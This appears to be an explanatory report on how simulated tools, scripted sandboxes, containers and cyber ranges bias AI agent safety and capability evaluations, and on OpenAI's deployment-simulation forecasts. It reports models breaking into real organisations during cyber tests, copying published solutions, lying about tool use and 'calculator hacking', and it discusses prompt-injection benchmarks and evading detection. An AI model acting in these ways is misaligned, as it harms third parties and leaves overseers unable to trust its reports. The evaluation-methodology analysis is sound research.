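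In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models simulate tools. They took 400 tool calls from 167 small programmed environments and asked seven models to predict the reply to each call and every change to the stored data. They got the correct answers by running the tool's code. Each prompt contained the complete current state and the tool's code, so the models did not have to remember anything.

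| Number of changes the call makes | Calls | Resulting state exactly right (range over seven models) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The models were nearly perfect on calls that changed nothing and poor on calls that changed anything. The slight recovery in the last row comes from repetitive calls, such as one that blocks ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Switching on the models' reasoning mode hardly helped, raising the share of state-changing calls they got right from 10 to 23 per cent without it to 19 to 25 per cent with it. Sending an email probably belongs in the third row, because it can add a message to the sender's folder and another to the recipient's, write a log entry, and update the time of last contact.

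Exact matching is a harsh standard, and some of the changes were impossible to predict. A timestamp, for example, depends on when the code runs. Liu and colleagues give figures for six models. On calls with three or more changes, unpredictable values appeared in 23 to 28 per cent of each model's failures. Even if all of those failures were counted as correct, the best of the six would still get the state wrong more than half of the time.

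The wrong states are also hard to notice. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong states on these larger calls came with exactly the right reply. An agent that reads "Message sent" can't tell that the simulator has failed to record the message, and neither can a judge who reads only the transcript. The error shows up several steps later, when the agent looks in the sent folder and the message isn't there.

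Some of the errors involve invented facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 had to simulate an analysis of one stock, Toyota, but it also reported on Sony, with a full set of invented figures. It also rejected a request to complete a task, saying the task was already complete, although the prompt gave its status as "in progress". Four models rejected three wildlife sightings that the tool should have accepted. One said the sightings were duplicates within a minute of each other, though they were more than eleven days apart, and the other three wrongly said the latitudes were invalid.

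A simulator can be too strict as well as too permissive. If it rejects the agent's email for a made-up reason, the agent may give up, and the evaluator will record fewer harmful results than a real mail server would have allowed.

ToolEmu's validation suggests that it is useful but raises many false alarms. According to Li and colleagues, human reviewers confirmed 68.8 per cent of the failures it identified as real-world risks. They call the remaining 31.2 per cent a false positive rate, which is misleading because that term normally means the share of safe runs that raise an alarm, and this figure is the share of alarms that were false. It also doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu missed. But the method takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox, so it is a good choice for a first search as long as someone then checks the alarms or rebuilds the worst cases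 with real software.

Better information should also make a simulator more accurate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes giving the simulator the original conversation and a database of past tool calls and their results.

### Scripted tools

A scripted tool behaves the same way every time and has only the state its author programmed. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, built one for a task close to the email example. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager sends quarterly updates to clients, using a database of 415 invented contacts. The email tool writes each message to a log and returns success. Nothing leaves the machine, and the addresses use a domain that can't receive mail. If the agent attached the client list, the log would show the attempt, but no message could bounce and no recipient could reply.

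During piloting, Voroshilov found four faults in his sandbox, none of which produced an error message:

- A search in a format the tool didn't recognise returned an empty list, so the agent concluded that nobody matched.
- The tool ignored misspelled field names, so a search that the agent meant as a filter returned the whole database.
- Every request for portfolio figures returned the same plausible numbers, which meant that the agent could not discover its own mistakes.
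- A broad search returned the first fifty records, and these happened to be the clients whom the agent was allowed to contact.

The last fault made the agent look safe, because it couldn't reach the people it was not supposed to email. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. He invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. Separately, his analysis at first counted emails as sent even when a control had blocked them, and this error reversed the result of one of his experiments.

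*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents OASIS, a benchmark of 435 tasks whose tools return prepared outputs instead of running programmed behaviour. Before any agent ran, the team generated a set of tool outputs for each task and corrected them by hand. When a run starts, the sandbox loads the set for the task's identifier. When the agent calls one of the 53 tools, a matching step compares the call with the prepared entries and returns the output that fits. The sandbox also keeps earlier outputs for later calls to use.

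In the email example, the prepared set of replies might contain a listing of the folder, the contents of the summary and a confirmation from the mail tool. People have read every reply in advance, so this approach avoids the details an LLM simulator might invent. But the environment covers only what its designers foresaw. If an agent compresses the client list, uploads it and emails a link, the set may have no suitable reply.

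In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) get closer to real software by recording how it behaves. They set up test accounts on applications such as Slack and Instagram, and made both valid calls and deliberately faulty ones. They included faulty calls because a tool's documentation often leaves out its hidden limits and how it handles errors. A mock written from the documentation alone would probably accept an attachment that the real service rejects as too large. A language model then used the recordings to write Python code that reproduces the applications' behaviour, including their error messages, and keeps a store of users, chats and calendars that changes as the agent works. Because this code runs without the language model during the test, deleted items can't reappear halfway through.

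### Containers and live systems

In a container, the agent's email goes through real software. *AgentCanary* (2026) gives agents a Linux system with its own mail, web and name-lookup services, all cut off from the outside. A message with the client list would arrive in a mailbox that the evaluator can open. If the agent attaches the wrong version and sends a correction, the mailbox contains both messages. According to *AgentCanary*, predefined responses fail to capture partial completion, error recovery and behaviour that depends on earlier state, among other things.

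Containers still leave things out. *AgentCanary* replaces outside services with stand-ins that copy their format and basic functions, so an agent that uses an external file-sharing site is again using a scripted tool. The consultant and the colleague who might have noticed the attachment are also missing. Isolation can also fail. An audit of *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software, found that an early version gave processes on the agent's side access to the controls of the grader's containers. The team replaced that configuration, and the benchmark now tests its isolation with live probes.

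A live test leaves out the least about the mail system, but it limits what an evaluator can responsibly try. An evaluator shouldn't give an agent a real client list to test whether the agent leaks it. They can use a dummy file and an address they control instead, but this makes the test somewhat artificial again. Wang and colleagues add that using real personal accounts requires private data and a lot of manual preparation, and that such tests are hard to reproduce. For example, the mail provider may change its spam filter between runs.

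Some tests mix real and artificial material. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that answer questions by searching the web. The agent receives genuine search results, and the harness adds one unreliable page written by a language model. Getting such a page into a real search engine's results would have been expensive and might have misled ordinary users, whereas nobody outside the test sees this one. The test is still realistic in the part that matters most, since the agent has to pick out one bad source among real ones.

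### Do realistic environments make agents look less safe?

Li and colleagues report higher rates of unsafe behaviour in higher-fidelity benchmarks. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers. Unsafe behaviour occurred in 50 to 86 per cent of its safety-vulnerable tasks, even with harmless prompts, compared with ToolEmu's figure of 23.9 per cent. They conclude that relying heavily on simpler environments may produce "dangerously optimistic estimates".

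These two figures can't support that conclusion. The 23.9 per cent is for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while OpenAgentSafety's 50 to 86 per cent is a range over several models, so the fair comparison is between 23.9 and 50 per cent. OpenAgentSafety's rate also covers only tasks in which a safety problem could arise. The two benchmarks also differed in their tasks, their scoring and the generation of models they tested.

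Other results contradict the pattern. Agent-SafetyBench belongs to the scripted level, and the 16 agents tested on it behaved safely only 30.4 per cent of the time on average. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) also used simulated tools in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They judged 47.1 per cent of runs unsafe across 12 agents, with several models above 70 per cent. In their tests, another model played a user who pressed the agent to cut corners, which may explain the high rate better than the simulated tools do.

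Li and colleagues provide better evidence elsewhere in the same paper, where they ran or collected results for the same 12 models on four benchmarks. Averaging their figures over the models gives:

| Benchmark | Source of the danger | Level | Average unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in data | Scripted | 4% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests from the user | Scripted | 15% (11 models) |
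| ODCV-Bench | Pressure to meet targets | Container | 33% |
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in data | Container | 79% |

Both container benchmarks have higher rates here, and differences between models can't explain it. But the AgentDojo figure of 79 per cent looks suspicious. Every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in AgentDojo, and none did in InjecAgent. The paper calculates the AgentDojo rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the result would be reversed, and the correct average would be 21 per cent. Li and colleagues defend the result on the grounds that models rank similarly across most of the benchmark's workspaces, but the rankings would be just as similar if the score were reversed. Even if the 79 per cent is right, the four benchmarks use different tasks and tools, and two of them test different threats.

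Differences unrelated to fidelity can easily produce gaps of this size. When Voroshilov kept his environment the same but removed the sentence defining which clients the agent could contact, the number of runs in which the agent emailed people it shouldn't have rose from 4 to 13 out of 15. In Ma and colleagues' runs of the OASIS tasks, Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 27 per cent of the harmful tasks when it chose its own tools and 70 per cent when it was given the right tool at each step.

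The mechanism Li and colleagues propose is also doubtful. They cite "security by incompetence", a phrase from the live benchmark WASP for attacks that fail because the agent is not capable enough to carry them out. But incompetence should matter more with real software, so realism would make weak agents look safer. An agent that can't operate a real mail program leaks nothing, while a scripted tool that accepts any reasonable call lets the same agent "send" the file.

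An agent makes its first call before it has seen any result, so the environment's fidelity cannot explain a difference in first calls between two benchmarks. That difference comes from the model, the prompt or the available tools.

### The same task in two environments

A few studies hold the task fixed and change part of the environment. *RT-Safe* (2026) tests agents that control a body moving through a simulated space. In one mode the world freezes while the model thinks, and in the other it keeps moving. Over 288 pairings of model and task, collisions rose from 3.31 to 6.38 per episode when the world kept moving. The ranking also changed, with Grok going from relatively few collisions to the most of any model. The instructions about timing differed between the modes, but the starting positions and controls were the same. An ordinary email test also freezes time, since no new message arrives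 while the model composes its reply.

Two other studies changed the simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people as users of the same agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. This is the best evidence that simulations are too convenient, though it concerns simulated users and not simulated tools. *GAUGE* (2026) swapped one simulated user for another at the same level of fidelity. Of the runs that satisfied the user, 43.6 per cent had actually failed when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, compared with 66.7 per cent when GPT-5.4 did.

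These studies show that details of the environment matter, but they change the clock or the user, so they don't establish that more realism means more unsafe behaviour. Testing that claim would require running the same email task, with the same agent, prompt and grader, on a mail server simulated by a language model, one simulated by a script, and a real one.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) suggests why a single scale of realism may be the wrong way to compare test environments. It borrows a division from robotics and separates what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds, and how the evaluator scores the result. A container with a real mail server responds realistically, but if its inbox holds three messages, all about the confidential file, what the agent observes is much less realistic than it would be in a good recorded log.

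### When a simulation is the better test

The most obvious reason to use simulation is safety. An evaluator testing whether an agent leaks client lists should expect some runs to end in a leak, so the tests have to run where a leak does no harm.

Repeatability matters almost as much. A scripted mailbox can give every model the same messages in the same order, so differences in results can't come from differences in the inbox. It also makes large samples practical. Jia and colleagues ran 25,728 episodes, which would not have been feasible with real accounts and human supervision.

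Simulation also lets evaluators create rare situations on demand. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3 per cent of top-ranked search results came from content farms or similar low-quality sites, and that turning on search changed an agent's yes-or-no answer in only 46 of 1,000 health questions. An evaluator who waited for the live web to mislead an agent would have to sit through many uneventful runs. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) instead uses a container that can produce missing files, refused permissions and network errors when needed. An evaluator could use the same method to make the mail server reject the summary and see whether the agent tries a riskier way of sending it.

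The objection is that an evaluator can simulate only the difficulties someone thought of. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that synthetic environments often simplify real problems and cover a limited range of scenarios. A safe result may mean only that the test gave the agent no real opportunity to fail. To check for this, Dong and colleagues keep a test case only if a baseline agent produces the harmful result when the planted page is present but not when it is absent. For the email test, this would mean confirming that some agent sends the client list, but doesn't when the folder holds only the summary.

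Robotics researchers run some of the same trials in simulation and in the real world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few paired real ones. How much the simulated trials improve precision depends on how well they predict the real results, and where the correlation was low, they did not improve it at all.

A standard result in statistics shows why. Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ cases both in simulation and for real, and a very large number in simulation only. If the real outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation with the simulated ones is $\rho$, the best linear correction gives an estimate of the real rate with variance of about

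$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2}{n},$$

compared with $\sigma^2/n$ from the real trials alone. With a correlation of 0.9, 20 paired trials are worth about 105 unpaired real ones. With a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about 22, and thousands of simulated emails have added almost nothing.

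## Do simulated targets overstate or understate dangerous capabilities?

Simulated targets can both overstate and understate dangerous capabilities, even within one test. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack a commercial training network of 15 machines holding 27 hidden flags. Claude Opus 4.5 found at most one flag in eight of ten runs because the connection dropped or a tool hung. Its best run found 8, so an average over all ten would have badly understated its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, reached 19 flags, but it had looked up published solutions online, and only 14 of the flags were judged valid after checking.

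Cyber evaluations show the errors most clearly, and the table lists the main ones.

| Feature of the test | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches the network | Overstates | The agent can set off any number of alarms at no cost |
| The designers planted a weakness | Overstates | A way in is certain to exist |
| Few machines, no users, instant replies | Mostly overstates | There is little to search through, and nothing changes during the attack |
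| Published solutions are within reach | Overstates | The agent can copy an answer |
| A machine or file is broken | Understates | No attacker could succeed |
| No internet, or missing tools | Understates | A real attacker would have them |
| The run ends early | Understates | The agent might have succeeded later |
| No forgotten accounts or neglected machines | Understates | Real networks collect easy ways in |

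Cutting off internet access makes a test less likely to overstate an agent's capabilities, because the agent can't look up published solutions, but more likely to understate them, because it also loses resources a real attacker would use. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI had given agents internet access in a cyber evaluation so that they would have those resources. AISI tightened the controls after some agents acted against real people.

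The same errors arise outside security. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room on a saved copy of a travel site. If it leaves the recorded pages, it hits a dead end and fails a task it could have completed on the live site. But the copy also lacks the pop-ups, sold-out rooms and checks for automated visitors that might have stopped the agent on the live site. The score alone doesn't show which error is larger.

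### Puzzles, ranges and real networks

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill on one target. The agent has to retrieve hidden information, and the designer knows that this is possible. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50 per cent in 2025, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

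A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where the agent must chain many such steps together. AISI estimates that a person would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack mentioned earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The range had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have triggered an alert.

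A simple calculation shows how much that omission could matter. Suppose each of the 32 steps has an independent 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. An agent that would always succeed on the unwatched range would then succeed on the watched one with probability

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19.$$

If the chance of an alarm is 1 per cent per step, the figure is 0.72. The 5 and 1 per cent rates are invented, and an unmonitored range provides no way to estimate the real rate.

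Real networks add defenders and staff who need the systems to keep working, and they may have no way in. They are also usually much larger than simulated targets. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which ARTEMIS, a system of several agents, outperformed nine of ten human security testers on a live university network of 8,000 machines. That is good evidence that the skill carries over to at least one real network, although the result compares ARTEMIS with people and doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

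### What happens when someone defends the range

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in hour-long sessions on the same simulated networks, with and without AI agents defending them.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine defended | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

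Defending one machine out of thirty made almost no difference, because the attacker used the others. (The paper still credits a defender that changed nothing with preventing 33 per cent of captures, since the attacker had missed ten flags anyway.)

The zeros in the last row don't prove that undefended ranges grossly overstate what an attacker can do. The defenders had administrator access, and in the larger network they won by making every server unreachable. A company can't do this, because its staff and customers need the servers. The score counts only captured flags, so a defender can get a perfect score by taking the whole business offline.

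Results on two professional ranges were more mixed. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had full knowledge of the network. The number of machines the attacker took over fell from 16 to zero in a military scenario and by 45 per cent on a company network, where the attack also took about three times as long. When a smaller model defended the company network, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. Some of the paper's authors work for the firm that supplies both ranges, and that firm has an interest in showing that defenders make them harder.

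An attacker's score against an AI defender depends on both the attacker and the defender. If the score drops from one year to the next, the defender may have improved, so an evaluator who wants to track the attacker has to use the same defender each time.

Other tests include more ordinary protections. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading models could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, in some cases getting past defences on the target machine. When AISI let models probe a staging copy of its own cloud platform, the models found misconfigurations, but the monitoring flagged their repeated attempts to assume credentials. A model can succeed and be detected in the same exercise, and a range that records only success doesn't show the detection.

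### A harder range, solved

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, corrects some of these faults. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The range simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

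Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cyber range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for "a lot longer". The two Astra models already differ on it only in speed and price. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older one took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

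The result removes one objection to range scores, that models succeed only because a designer left them a way in. Several others remain. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A network fault also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped part of the intended problem. These conditions make the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network.

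But the range also had no real users and none of the old systems that clutter most organisations' networks. A tidy network built with expert help may be harder to break into than an ordinary one that has been neglected for ten years. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. It tested the models with their safeguards off, which is right for measuring what they can do, though the public would not get the same performance.

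The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on both scoped tasks and real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 per cent on scoped tasks in attacking simulated networks and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting weaknesses. On FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 per cent. It solved 63 per cent of the challenges rated easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. (The medium ones turned out harder than the hard ones, so the difficulty ratings, which are predictions, are only roughly right.)

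The tasks differ, so the drop from 100 to 38 per cent doesn't measure the effect of realism alone. Still, anyone who had seen only the scoped scores would have expected the model to do much better on real products. Tests on real software can be simplified too. One of the flaws GPT-6 Astra exploited was in a browser component, and Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for that test.

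GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection (52 and 51 per cent), although Astra did better in every other category. A range without defenders doesn't test evasion, so models may improve much faster on such ranges than against monitored targets.

Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict Zero Energy. Irregular and AISI probably mean different things by "hardened". AISI's range follows many good practices across a whole network, but its updates are older and nobody is on duty.

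### What the 2026 incidents add

In several 2026 evaluations, models reached real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems over the same summer, and that basic means were enough in most of the cases.

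So some real targets can be breached with less skill than the hardest benchmarks require. The incidents also weaken the criticism that undefended ranges are unrealistic, because neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed the intrusion. A range that nobody monitors is a fair model of targets like these.

In two of the three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. A grader that checked only for the flag on the simulated machine would presumably have recorded a failure in a run where the model had broken into a real company, greatly understating the model's dangerous capabilities.

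The incidents don't show how often such attacks would succeed. Anthropic found six among 141,006 runs, but that ratio is meaningless as a success rate, because most of the 141,006 runs gave the model no reason to approach a real system, and Anthropic picked out the six by their outcome. Anthropic also cautions that the incidents were not a controlled experiment.

The rate depends on the question as well. In one incident, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Suppose one system in 10,000 is weak enough for a given model. Against a particular company, the model would nearly always fail. But an attacker who doesn't care which company falls, and who tries 9,000 systems, would find at least one victim with probability

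$$1 - 0.9999^{9000} \approx 0.59.$$

A range measures something closer to the chance against a particular company. Much ordinary crime resembles the search for any victim.

Evidence from actual attackers fits this picture. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the NCSC thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. It also describes the activity as noisy and easy to detect, but such attacks still succeed where nobody is monitoring for them.

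### What a pass and a fail allow someone to infer

| Environment | A pass is evidence that | A fail may only mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | The model has the skill when a solution exists | The task was broken or a tool was missing |
| Range without defenders | It can carry out a whole attack on a similar, poorly watched network | It got stuck early, before reaching the part of interest |
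| Range with defenders | It can beat that defence on that network | The defender had an unrealistic advantage |
| Real software, no planted flaws | It can find or exploit a weakness in a product people use | No weakness was within reach |
| Live network | It can break into that target | This particular target was well protected |

These interpretations of a pass assume that the agent solved the task itself rather than copying a published solution. From Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

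If GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs were independent, 12 successes rule out a true success rate below $0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$ at 95 per cent confidence. That is strong evidence about the model's performance on Zero Energy. We can't use it to estimate the model's chances against a company with a security team on duty, because no run tested that.

Ten failures in ten independent runs are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task, because they are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$. Even a 10 per cent rate could be worth an attacker's money. At $168 per attempt, one success would cost $1,680 on average. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success for this reason. This calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying, but a target that detects the first attempt may block the next nine.

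It also matters why a model fails. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI therefore drew no conclusion about the model's skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that AISI's ranges in general can't show whether a model lacks cyber skill or just loses track of a long plan. A better scaffold might keep the model from losing track.

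Failures on a task are easier to interpret when we know that someone has solved it under the same conditions. Zero Energy had no planted way in, so it might have been impossible, and early failures on it would have been hard to interpret. Two models have now solved it repeatedly, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about that model and its set-up. For most of FrontierCyber's harder challenges, neither model that Irregular compared has produced such a solution.

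A pass on an undefended range is usually enough for a regulator or developer to decide that a model needs safeguards, provided the agent didn't cheat. Many real organisations are poorly defended, and the safeguards exist partly to protect them. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability, a threshold in its own safety rules, and AISI said that the Zero Energy results support this. The same pass is much weaker evidence about whether a particular company's defences will hold, so that company should look for results from a network with similar monitoring and a team that responds to attacks.

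A model's failure at a task should not be enough to justify removing safeguards unless the evaluator has checked that the task was solvable, the tools worked and the agent was not cut off early. Even then, the result applies only to the model tested.

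## Can simulated tools predict how a model behaves in deployment?

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it on old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often it will misbehave. OpenAI can then check the forecasts against how the model behaves with real users. The forecasts usually got the direction right when a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common. But the forecast rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real product.

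### How the forecasts work

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls the method deployment simulation. Suppose OpenAI is about to release model X while people still use model Y.

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with Y and removes identifying information. In each one it picks a user message, keeps everything up to and including that message, and discards the rest. The part it keeps is called the prefix.
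2. Model X writes the next response, in an environment as close to the real product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each response against a fixed list of known kinds. The share of responses in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the rates.

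A rate measured this way can serve directly as a forecast because the sample contains ordinary requests in the proportions people make them. A test built from difficult prompts measures how a model handles them, but not how often people will send them.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Of its 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed content, such as hate, and the other 9 mostly cover dishonest conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The team excluded business customers, outside developers, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts provide little evidence about the most agentic uses. Each forecast also covers only a single response, with no reply from the user.

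The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the team finalized them before any of its members had seen the real rates. It made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not quite precede the model's release. The team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and filed a second on 20 April, when the model was already in use.

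### How accurate they were

These are six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
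| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two rows are impressive. Lying about tools tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

For nine of the content categories, the team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real adversarial prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of misbehaviour in deployment changed at least 1.5-fold on 13 occasions in these categories. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54 per cent). However, three of the adversarial prompts' six misses were for extremism, where none of the four models failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7.

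Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. This overstates how well the simulation predicts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5-fold, but the largest error is 21-fold for the simulation and less than sixfold for the reused rates.

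The team's preregistered test also showed no advantage for the simulation, which was closer than the reused rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. That average depends heavily on three categories. The simulation did much better than the reused rates on lying about tools, but that gain was smaller than its combined losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

The team points out that the simulation did better where it matters most, beating the reused rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. But this comparison favours the simulation, because reused rates are bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in categories chosen for changing that much. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be.

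### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate the two, the team ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations, and $r(X)$ for X's real rate. Then

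$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the error from the difference in conversations, with the same model and simulated environment. The second is the error from the difference in environments, with the same model and source of conversations. If one factor is above 1 and the other below it, the two errors partly cancel.

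In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that its audit would have caught it in a simulation before that release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast implied that the problem had nearly gone away since GPT-5.2, but the rate had tripled.

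The full error is a factor of about 21. Different conversations caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any of the 20 categories, so the environment must account for a factor of at least $21 / 2.5 \approx 8$. This means that with the same model and the same source of messages, GPT-5.4 hacked the calculator at most about 4 times per 100,000 responses in the simulation, compared with 35 in the real product.

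The team suspects that most of its environment error came from generating responses with different software from that used to serve real users, which it has since fixed. It doesn't say which difference suppressed calculator hacking. The behaviour is one odd use of one tool, so a small change in how the simulation described or offered the browser might have been enough to suppress it. Poor fidelity evidently didn't ruin every forecast about tools, since the forecast for lying about tools came from the same simulation.

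One way to reduce environment error is to compare simulations of the old and new models. If the environment halves the rate for both, the ratio between the two rates is still correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this, and forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. The correction works only if the environment affects both models equally. In the harassment category, the simulation gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both far below the real rates, and missed a small rise in the real rate between the two models.

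The same card reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold, a clear improvement, and most of the remaining error looks like noise. But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the previous release that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. The method's main advantage is that anyone can later compare its forecasts with the outcome, and that advantage is lost if the method changes every few months.

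Privacy measures can also introduce errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, and OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused some of it.

### What the method can't see

Rare behaviour is out of reach. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would contain at least one case with probability

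$$1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.10,$$

while a product with a billion conversations would produce about a hundred. Adversarial tests are still necessary for failures of this kind, even though they can't say how often the failures will happen.

Another problem is that outside auditors don't have the conversations. The OpenAI team tried its method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation picked the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is accurate enough to be useful for a first look at a model, but much too inaccurate for deciding whether to release one.

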